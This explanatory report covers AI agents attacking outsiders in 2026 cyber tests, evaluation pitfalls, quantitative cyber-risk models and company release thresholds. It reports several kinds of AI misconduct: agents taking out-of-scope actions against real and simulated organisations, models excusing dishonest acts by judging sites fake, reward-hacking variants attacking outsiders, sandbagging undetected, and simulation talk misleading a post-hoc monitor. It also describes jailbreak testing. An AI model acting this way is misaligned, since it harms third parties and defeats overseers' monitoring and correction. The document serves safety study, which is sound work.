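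All these explanations involve training, for which the evidence is least complete. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, which could favour reasoning that permits them to continue. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2 to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, but the rate fell as training went on, which would be unexpected if the rewards were encouraging it. In roughly 0.025% of episodes, the model correctly judged that a website was fake and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour, which may have taught it a habit that is dangerous on real websites.

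Late in the development of Mythos 5, Anthropic probably made matters worse by choosing to release a version trained without exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked. It had also trained a version with these exercises, but it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. Employees also found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more exercises of this kind. The resulting model had a median score for biased reasoning of 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

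Anthropic also deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in exercises that encouraged "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. Rewarding shortcuts can therefore lead a model to attack outsiders, though the experiment does not establish that such rewards caused the real attacks.

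### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, relying largely on Claude's written reasoning. It took a harsher view in September because of the new experiments, not because it had learned anything new about the network connection. It wrote then that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It also found that its checks before release had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October the company took an equally severe view of the model's behaviour in AISI's test.

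Some commentators still emphasise the test set-up. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argues that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but that testers can easily create the conditions for an attack. It recommends restricting internet access as the first line of defence. AISI has admitted that its design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour "to some degree", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

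The critics are right that isolating the agent would have kept it from reaching a stranger's project. But many products give agents internet access on purpose. Whether a model stops when it reaches something outside its task matters a great deal to the people it might affect, and fixing the test network does not make the model more likely to stop.

### When an agent recognises the test

Propensity tests can be misleading when an agent knows it is being tested, a problem that most capability tests avoid. The agent can still show its full hacking skill, but it may attack or hold back only because it is in a test. The test exaggerates the danger if the agent attacks only because it has correctly noticed that the victims are fake, and understates the danger if the agent behaves well because it suspects that its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) is being tested.

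GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's scenarios that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and the other models in less than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. Its 32% could therefore be too high an estimate of what it would do to real people, although its actions still broke the rules of the task.

Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models that followed it raised the possibility much more often while they worked. Their lower attack rates might reflect better alignment, better detection of tests or both, and AISI could not separate the two.

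A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent recognises the test in a share r of runs and never attacks in those. If p is its attack rate in the remaining runs, the rate the tester observes is

(1 − r) × p.

Suppose an agent attacks outsiders in 1% of tests, but never in a test it recognises as one. Its true rate of attack would be 2% if it recognised half the tests, and 10% if it recognised nine tenths. Nobody knows with any confidence what share of tests an agent recognises, because it can recognise a test without writing that it has.

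OpenAI's replay of ordinary work reduces the problem of models recognising tests but does not remove it. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of those runs and in Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where this happened with either model, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness of testing does not explain the improvement. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found such awareness in 41 to 51% of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction.

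Much of this research also depends on the models' own accounts of what they were doing, which may be incomplete or wrong. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers when Anthropic asked an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the model's operators would not read. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one tool's output suggested that the model was registering its surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence because these tools can produce made-up explanations.

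Such reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch an attack. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a run after it finishes, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package run, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The problem may grow, since newer models have more control over what they write in their reasoning. In a test by OpenAI, Astra followed instructions about the style or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol in reasoning of similar length.

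Counting actions relies less on self-reports, although Anthropic's researchers trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling, mainly because they have more experience with those methods. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a harmful action as important evidence even when the agent says it is in a simulation. Agents sometimes mistake real work for a test too. In the real work that OpenAI used for its replay, 0.76% of the original runs contained reasoning about being evaluated.

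## Turning test results into estimates of risk

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, and Epoch AI notes that sceptics considered it about equal to Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Far more people could use GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's filters blocked most of what it could do in such tests.

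A score measures what an AI model does under test conditions. The risk to outsiders also depends on who can use the model, how often they attack, how well their victims defend themselves and what a break-in costs. A score can't be read directly as the chance that an attack succeeds, either. AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test single skills, so solving 73% of them does not mean a model has a 73% chance of breaking into a company.

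### The basic formula

Risk analysts usually multiply these factors for each kind of attack and add up the results:

R = Σ (N × A × P × D).

For each scenario, N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success. R is the expected damage per year. A scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a method, so that fraudulent invoices and attacks on power grids are not averaged together.

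All the figures in this table are illustrative. They describe hypothetical criminals who break into dental practices, copy patient records and demand money not to publish them.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 100 | People with little skill can take part |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 80 | Agents do most of the searching and testing |
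| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% | Agents write better exploits |
| Average damage | $100,000 | $80,000 | Newcomers pick smaller practices |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $48 million | |

No factor more than doubles, but the expected damage is almost five times as large. Capability tests mostly help estimate the chance of success, which rises by only half here. The number of groups depends much more on price, access and safeguards. If refusals and filters kept out half of the 50 newcomers, the expected damage would fall to $36 million.

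Average damage is hard to estimate because the best-known cases are the most expensive. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. Ordinary ransoms are much smaller. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites $91 million in ransoms from about 1,700 US attacks by the LockBit ransomware operation, or roughly $53,000 per attack.

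The ransom is also only part of the loss. CSIS notes that victims face disruption, legal fees and recovery costs whether or not they pay. An incompetent attacker can do more damage than a competent one, as the JADEPUFFER agent did when it encrypted data without saving the key.

### Updating an estimate with a Bayesian network

Evidence about these factors comes from many sources and keeps changing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining this evidence in a Bayesian network. The paper objects to fixed cut-offs that treat an AI model as risky above a certain capability level and safe below it, because they ignore how likely each outcome is.

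A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a few possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first variable's state affects the second's probabilities. When someone learns the state of one variable, an algorithm recalculates the probabilities of the others.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. They divide AI's contribution into realistic writing, personal targeting and automation, and also consider whether the volume of attacks is growing. Their sample network includes defences such as email filters and staff training as variables, and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. It shows the structure but doesn't estimate the risk.

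A smaller version with two causes shows the arithmetic. The first cause is whether an AI model writes phishing emails of expert quality, which analysts initially consider 30% likely. The second is the company's filter, which is equally likely to be a new one that lets 5% of malicious emails through or an old one that lets 50% through. These figures are invented, but the click rates come from an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite. In that experiment, 54% of recipients clicked when AI wrote personalised emails, about as many as when human experts wrote them, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

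On average, 27.5% of the emails get past the filter. The average click rate for those is 0.3 × 54% + 0.7 × 12%, or 24.6%. An email therefore has a 6.8% chance of leading to a click.

Now suppose the AI model passes a blind test of its emails. Experts judge that a model with expert-level writing would pass 90% of the time and a weaker one 20% of the time. The probability that the model writes at expert level becomes

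(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66,

and the chance of a click per email rises to about 11%. If the analysts then learn that the company has the new filter, the chance falls to 2%. In this example, a fact about the victim matters more than the result of the model's test.

The calculation also works backwards, from an outcome to its likely causes. If an email led to a click, the probability that the model writes at expert level would rise from 66% to 90%. An investigator could use the same method to work out which cause probably contributed most to an incident.

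Experts help choose the variables and arrows, supply probabilities where data are missing, and judge how much a test result should count. If they thought a weaker model would pass the blind test 60% of the time, for example, a pass would raise the probability of expert-level writing only to 39%.

Jackson and colleagues suggest giving an expert's estimate the weight of a certain number of observed cases. For example, suppose an expert puts a click rate at 20% and the analysts count this as ten cases, two of them clicks. If 30 of 90 real emails then lead to clicks, the combined estimate is

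(2 + 30) ÷ (10 + 90) = 32%.

The expert's opinion matters less as the data accumulate.

Data on AI-enabled attacks are often poor. There is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability, and security companies' reports may exaggerate the threats those companies sell protection against. Even good counts can be hard to interpret. An industry group recorded 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. The first count predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so these counts alone are not enough to determine how much of the increase came from AI.

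### SaferAI's nine risk models

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has estimated risk in dollars. Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure. The researchers first estimate what each factor in a risk model would be without useful AI. They then ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given test score, and combine the answers.

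The most detailed example concerns groups of about ten criminals who break into firms with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in a public web application, steal data and then encrypt the firm's systems. To estimate the number of such groups, the researchers started from about 700 "affiliates", who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups attacked firms of this kind, that 40% of the groups attacking such firms both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups. Some of these shares come from industry surveys and others are guesses.

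The low and high values below mark a range that the researchers consider 90% likely to contain the true value.

| Factor, without AI | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Raising privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
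| Moving through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Controlling the infected machines | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting paid | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of completing the technical attack and a 1.9% chance of also getting paid. Ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would therefore complete about 128 attacks and collect about 38 ransoms a year. The total would range from one ransom in about 80 years if every factor took its low value to about 4,300 a year if every factor took its high value. Neither extreme is plausible, because a dozen separate estimates would all have to be wrong in the same direction. A computer therefore draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times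 to estimate how likely different totals are.

The researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI changes these factors. Each question described an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid researchers to report. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their disagreements and then answered again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the roles of five different security specialists.

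In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. An AI model that could solve every task on both benchmarks increased it further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, where AI seemed to reduce the expected damage. Claude's answers mentioned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But the result is weak evidence that AI hinders spies, because part of the decrease comes from how Claude expressed uncertainty. Some of the original ranges included a small chance of very large values, which raised the average. Claude often gave narrower ranges without those values, so the average fell even where Claude predicted little change.

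In the small-firm scenario, which both Claude and the human experts assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. The estimates for the eight scenarios that rely on Claude alone may therefore be too low.

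Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but the comparisons between stages may be more useful. In the small-firm scenario, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network for attackers without AI. The reverse was true for attackers using late-2025 AI. A firm that expected this shift might put more effort into separating the parts of its network. The estimates are also becoming outdated quickly. Mythos Preview has since solved every task on Cybench, which was half of the future scenario the researchers had treated as hypothetical.

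The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent, which can distort the total considerably. Suppose half of all groups make ten careful attempts a year with a 20% chance of success, and the other half make 70 careless ones with a 2% chance. Multiplying the average number of attempts (40) by the average chance of success (11%) gives 4.4 successes per group a year, but the true average is 1.7.

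SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but they can be updated only with an AI model's score on the two benchmarks, and they treat defences as fixed. The network that Jackson and colleagues propose can include better filters, staff training and incident reports, but nobody has yet put real numbers into it.

### Rates of unprompted attacks

If an agent attacks an outsider without instructions, there are no attackers to count. The formula can start from the number of runs instead:

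R = n × s × q × P × D.

Here n is the number of runs, s is the share of runs in which the agent is stuck on its task and can reach a useful outside target, and q is the chance that it attacks in that situation. As before, P is the chance of success and D is the damage.

For illustration, suppose agents with open web access make 10 million runs a year and one run in 1,000 creates such a situation. If the agents attack in 5% of these situations, succeed in 10% of the attacks and cause $20,000 of damage each time they succeed, the expected damage is $1 million a year. Replacing the 5% with the rates from AISI's scenarios changes the estimate to $60,000 for Mythos 5.1, which attacked in 0.3% of cases, and $12 million for Mythos 5, which attacked in 60%. The one-in-1,000 figure is even less certain than the attack rate, because developers have published little about how often ordinary tasks create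 such situations.

The real incidents in AISI's July tests give only a rough estimate of how often agents act out of scope. Agents did so in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 4.5% to 14%. But some agents reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs provide less information than 122 independent runs would. If they provided only as much as 40 independent runs, for example, the interval would be about 3% to 21%.

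The 8.2% also depends on how often AISI ran each model. Mythos 5 made up about a third of the runs but accounted for nine of the ten runs with out-of-scope actions. If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each had kept its own rate, the overall figure would have been about 3.4%.

Anthropic's first search found 6 such runs among 141,006, or 0.004%. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but the two figures measure different things.

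| | AISI | Anthropic's first search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the total | One comparison of two cyber ranges | Many security tests in which Claude could have had internet access |
| Internet connection | Deliberately open | Open by mistake in an unknown number of runs |
| Instructions | No specific ban on acting against outsiders | Claude was told it had no internet access |
| What counted | Any out-of-scope action, including failed attempts | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems |

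If only 600 of Anthropic's runs combined a live connection with a task on which the agent was stuck, the six runs it first counted would give a rate of 1%. If only 60 did, the rate would be 10%, which is within AISI's range. The six runs were also not independent, since four involved the same task and the same company. Anthropic later found a seventh run that its first count had missed.

Neither rate applies directly to agents in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and chosen a very hard task, and faulty instructions made the task seem impossible in some runs. AISI states that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. It would be more useful to measure how often ordinary agents get stuck within reach of an outside target, and to record what they do next.

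### How much defenders reduce the damage

Test scores may overstate real damage because attackers already have more flaws than they use. Murray and colleagues cite 2023 figures from the security company Qualys, which show that sample exploit code existed for more than 7,000 of that year's vulnerabilities, but ready-to-use exploits existed for only 206, or 0.77% of all vulnerabilities that year. The share that attackers exploited may differ somewhat, since they may leave a working exploit unused or keep one secret. Still, the figures suggest that a tenfold increase in known flaws would not lead to ten times as many break-ins.

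But criminals may have used so few flaws because skilled labour was scarce. In the small-firm scenario, Murray and colleagues found no shortage of vulnerable companies. They estimated that a group of ten could manage only about three attacks a week, mainly because people had to choose victims, move through networks and negotiate. Agents can now do much of this work. The figures for 2023 also predate agents that can write exploits, so the share of flaws with a working exploit may rise.

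Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and Anthropic launched Project Glasswing for this purpose when it announced Mythos Preview. But users remain exposed until the software's maker writes a fix and they install it. Attackers can also study the fix to learn what the flaw was. According to UK government figures cited by Murray and colleagues, criminals often have an exploit within a week of a fix's release, while 10% of devices may remain unpatched after four months.

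Suppose AI cuts the time that criminals need to exploit a known flaw from seven days to one. A firm that installs fixes after 30 days would be exposed for 29 days instead of 23, an increase of about a quarter. A firm that takes eight days would be exposed for seven days instead of one. The slower firm would still be in more danger, but its exposure would be about four times as long as the faster firm's, down from 23 times. Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the months after April 2026.

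AI can also stop attacks directly. In a study that Jackson and colleagues cite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing emails and raised no false alarms. Phishing would become about 36 times less effective if every company had such a filter and attackers did not adapt, but many companies won't have one, and attackers can rewrite their emails until a similar filter lets them through. Murray and colleagues left improvements in defence out of their risk models, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

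With AI, the groups in the dental example make 8,000 attempts a year instead of 2,000. To bring the expected damage back to $10 million, defenders would have to cut the chance of success from 7.5% to about 1.6%, which means stopping almost four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If they cut it to 3%, well below the rate before AI, the expected damage would still be $19 million.

How to include such reactions is disputed. In a discussion published with *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one critic argued that multiplying narrow estimates misses the most important effects. Companies improve their defences when losses mount, attackers run out of easy targets, and governments may step in, but very profitable attacks also attract more attackers. The critic preferred to ask experts for the total damage directly, since they can take these effects into account. SaferAI replied that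 experts who give only a total may have different scenarios in mind, and that estimating each factor separately shows where they disagree. The critic answered that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how to combine the answers.

SaferAI considers the static nature of its risk models probably their biggest drawback for now. For example, a single figure for attempts per attacker does not capture well how behaviour might change after the first attack of a given kind. SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare the results. It has not yet checked its estimates against real incidents, which would test either method better than agreement among experts. The researchers take encouragement from nuclear safety. The first major estimate of reactor risk, in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But in that estimate, seemingly minor faults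 contributed more to the danger than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed from such faults.

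## Company thresholds and the decision to release

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they have reliable risk estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the frameworks in which twelve AI companies explain how they handle such decisions. Few of the companies say clearly in them how much risk they would accept. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards.

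### How a framework works

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks only dangers that could cause "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. The three areas that meet these conditions are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

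For each area, OpenAI sets a threshold by describing an ability that would make severe harm considerably more likely, and chooses tests for that ability. It runs automated tests first, each with a score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. If the results are unclear, experts carry out slower and more expensive tests. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers could get the model to do.

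Staff then write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The second covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards block each one, and how much risk remains. A group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee provides oversight.

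The bar for severe harm is very high. Causing $200 billion in losses would take nearly 4 million ransoms of $53,000, the average that LockBit's US victims paid. Nothing that agents did to outsiders in 2026 came anywhere near this level. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms.

### The cyber thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes obstacles that now keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real attacks.

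A model with tools reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to produce working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many" well-defended critical systems in real use, with no human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish when a person supplies only a general goal.

OpenAI's High threshold mainly concerns an increase in familiar kinds of attacks, while its Critical threshold concerns attacks that defenders have little chance of anticipating. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model widely inside the company. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI had not worked out what those should be when it wrote the framework, so it committed to "halt further development" until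 it had.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The policy concerns catastrophes such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, so a company can hold back a model without a formal threshold. But outsiders then have no published rule to check the decision against.

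Google DeepMind and Meta both set cyber thresholds in their 2025 frameworks. Before releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the takeover of a well-protected company's network, and assesses how much a model would help someone cause them.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | Trigger | Required response | Internal use |
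|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Test results and expert judgement | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release | Misalignment safeguards before large-scale use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets | Test results and expert judgement | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Covered from development onwards |
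| Anthropic, July 2026 | None; the closest threshold concerns sabotage by misaligned AI | An AI has broad access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out such sabotage | Risk reports on capabilities, propensities and monitoring | Covered for sabotage |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model reaches this level; early-warning tests prompt preparation | Security for the weights; a safety case before release | Cyber safety case is for external release |
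| Meta, 2025 | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, mass use of zero-days, or large-scale fraud | The model alone would make such an outcome possible, or would bring it much closer | Stop development in the first case; do not release in the second | Access for a small group only |

Meta's threshold depends on whether its model uniquely makes an attack possible. If a rival's model already makes the attack possible, Meta's model no longer meets that condition, even if it is just as dangerous.

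### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first faced its Critical threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It based this on several days of test results and on expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

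OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. These rules required isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. The company also began monitoring the actions and written reasoning of every Astra agent.

Some of the slowdown came instead from OpenAI's work to secure its research systems after the attack on Hugging Face. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on its latest models for two weeks to do this work. On 18 August, its largest planned training run and many smaller jobs involving Astra were still on hold.

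OpenAI had not previously monitored all training runs in which models used tools. Under the new system, it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The agents at Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to get from one server process to administrator-level access, so a response within an hour could have stopped them early if the monitor had detected the problem. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

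Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have been inflated. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another internal test, with 22 targets inspired by software in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke into ten and Sol into one.

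The strongest evidence came from two long exercises on widely used software. OpenAI had experts supervise for safety but barred them from suggesting ideas or steering the research. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at a time. In one exercise, it had a working attack on a web browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In the other, Astra started with an ordinary user's rights on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

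On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The two exercises showed remarkable ability, but two targets are fewer than the "many" in the threshold, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. OpenAI was therefore judging what Astra could probably do against other targets. Its conclusion was cautious, since it could have argued from the same evidence that the model fell just short.

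OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first announcement. The framework allows this if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development until it had set a standard for Critical models. The company had also expected to update the framework before it possessed such a model, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. By then OpenAI had published new controls and delayed a lot of work, but had also continued some training and testing of Astra. It kept the promise if the August controls count as the missing standard, which OpenAI itself decides.

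### What "cannot rule out" means

A company can act only once it has shown that a model is dangerous, or whenever it cannot show that the model is safe. Missing evidence leads it to carry on under the first approach and to be cautious under the second. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra in August. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, states that the company has done this before, even without direct evidence that a model had crossed a threshold.

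A simple calculation shows why this can make sense. Let p be the chance that a model is Critical, L the expected damage if the company then releases it without stronger safeguards, and C the cost of delay and extra protection. If the safeguards would prevent the damage, they are worth their cost when

p × L > C.

Suppose delaying a release would cost $200 million and releasing a Critical model would cause $10 billion in damage. The company should delay if it sees more than a 2% chance that the model is Critical. If it delayed only when this was more likely than not, it would be accepting far too much risk.

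This approach also gives companies a reason to build better tests. A saturated benchmark can no longer rule out dangerous abilities, so a company that relies on it must treat each new model as dangerous. A model that can hide its abilities causes a similar problem. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. A low score alone would be a poor reason to rule out Critical for a model with that ability. However, the approach may lead a company to restrict harmless models because no available test can clear them.

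In the August announcement, OpenAI applied this burden of proof only to Astra's capabilities. For the release, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient, and the framework does not state how confident it must be in that judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that this omission keeps the document from being much of a commitment.

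### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI relies on four main layers of protection against people using Astra for attacks. The first is training the model to refuse. OpenAI tested this with prompts that other AI models had written to get around refusals. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

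This is a major improvement, but a persistent attacker can try again. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten prompts would give a 59% chance of at least one success.

The cyber classifiers form the second layer. A fast filter picks out conversations that may concern hacking and passes them to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. For riskier uses, another filter monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer while a separate check assesses whether it is harmful. If a classifier missed one in twenty of the requests that got past Astra's refusals, about 0.4% of the original requests would get through both layers. The figure could be much higher, because a request whose purpose is well disguised may get past both.

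Account monitoring, the third layer, checks for patterns that a single conversation would not reveal. For example, a filter that checked only one of the small jobs in the 2025 espionage campaign might have allowed it. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that repeatedly attempts to build exploits, and Astra can apply stricter rules to users who seem risky.

The last layer is verified access. Security professionals who prove their identity, or whose employers apply, can use a mode called Daybreak Blue, which allows more defensive work. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google also keep their most capable hacking configurations behind separate access programmes. Identity checks deter casual criminals, but an attacker could steal a verified user's account. OpenAI includes this risk in its threat model.

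To test the layers, OpenAI looked for jailbreaks, which are requests phrased or presented in ways that defeat the safeguards. It repeated attacks that had worked on earlier models, varied them, and used AI systems to search for new ones. One part of this search took an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. The internal testers could read Astra's reasoning and the filters' rules, which real attackers can't do.

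A jailbreak is also only useful for hacking if the model can still hack well, so OpenAI checked whether jailbroken versions could still build exploits. The known hacking jailbreaks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. The search for new jailbreaks found several that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found none that met the criteria for a serious jailbreak. These results suggest that getting past the safeguards takes considerable effort. But the testing lasted weeks, while attackers can keep looking for as long as the model is available. OpenAI also expects that some widely usable jailbreaks exist for any model of this type.

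None of this directly addresses attacks that nobody asked for. OpenAI relies mainly on alignment training to address those, and a second monitor checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has gone beyond its instructions. This monitor can pause or end a task, but it runs at the same time as the agent, so some harm may occur before it does. It also can't automatically pause certain requests that customers send through OpenAI's programming interface, because it can't link them into one continuous task.

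OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card also included AISI's finding that Astra sometimes attacked simulated outsiders. OpenAI knew about both weaknesses and still judged the combined safeguards sufficient.

### What the safeguards cost defenders

Defenders often need the same help as attackers. A security team may write an exploit for a flaw to find out whether it matters, and may have to analyse an intruder's code to understand a break-in. A filter that checks only the request therefore has little basis for telling defenders from attackers.

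OpenAI reported that Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that asked for an exploit to demonstrate a flaw when it had its standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. A small company's only security employee, who has never applied for verified access, therefore gets almost no help with this work from the public version. Before the release, OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. It also warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

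Hugging Face ran into this problem during the attack in July. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that Hugging Face's response team first tried a model from a leading American laboratory, which the company did not name. The model's safeguards obstructed the team's work against agents that ran without such safeguards, so the team switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

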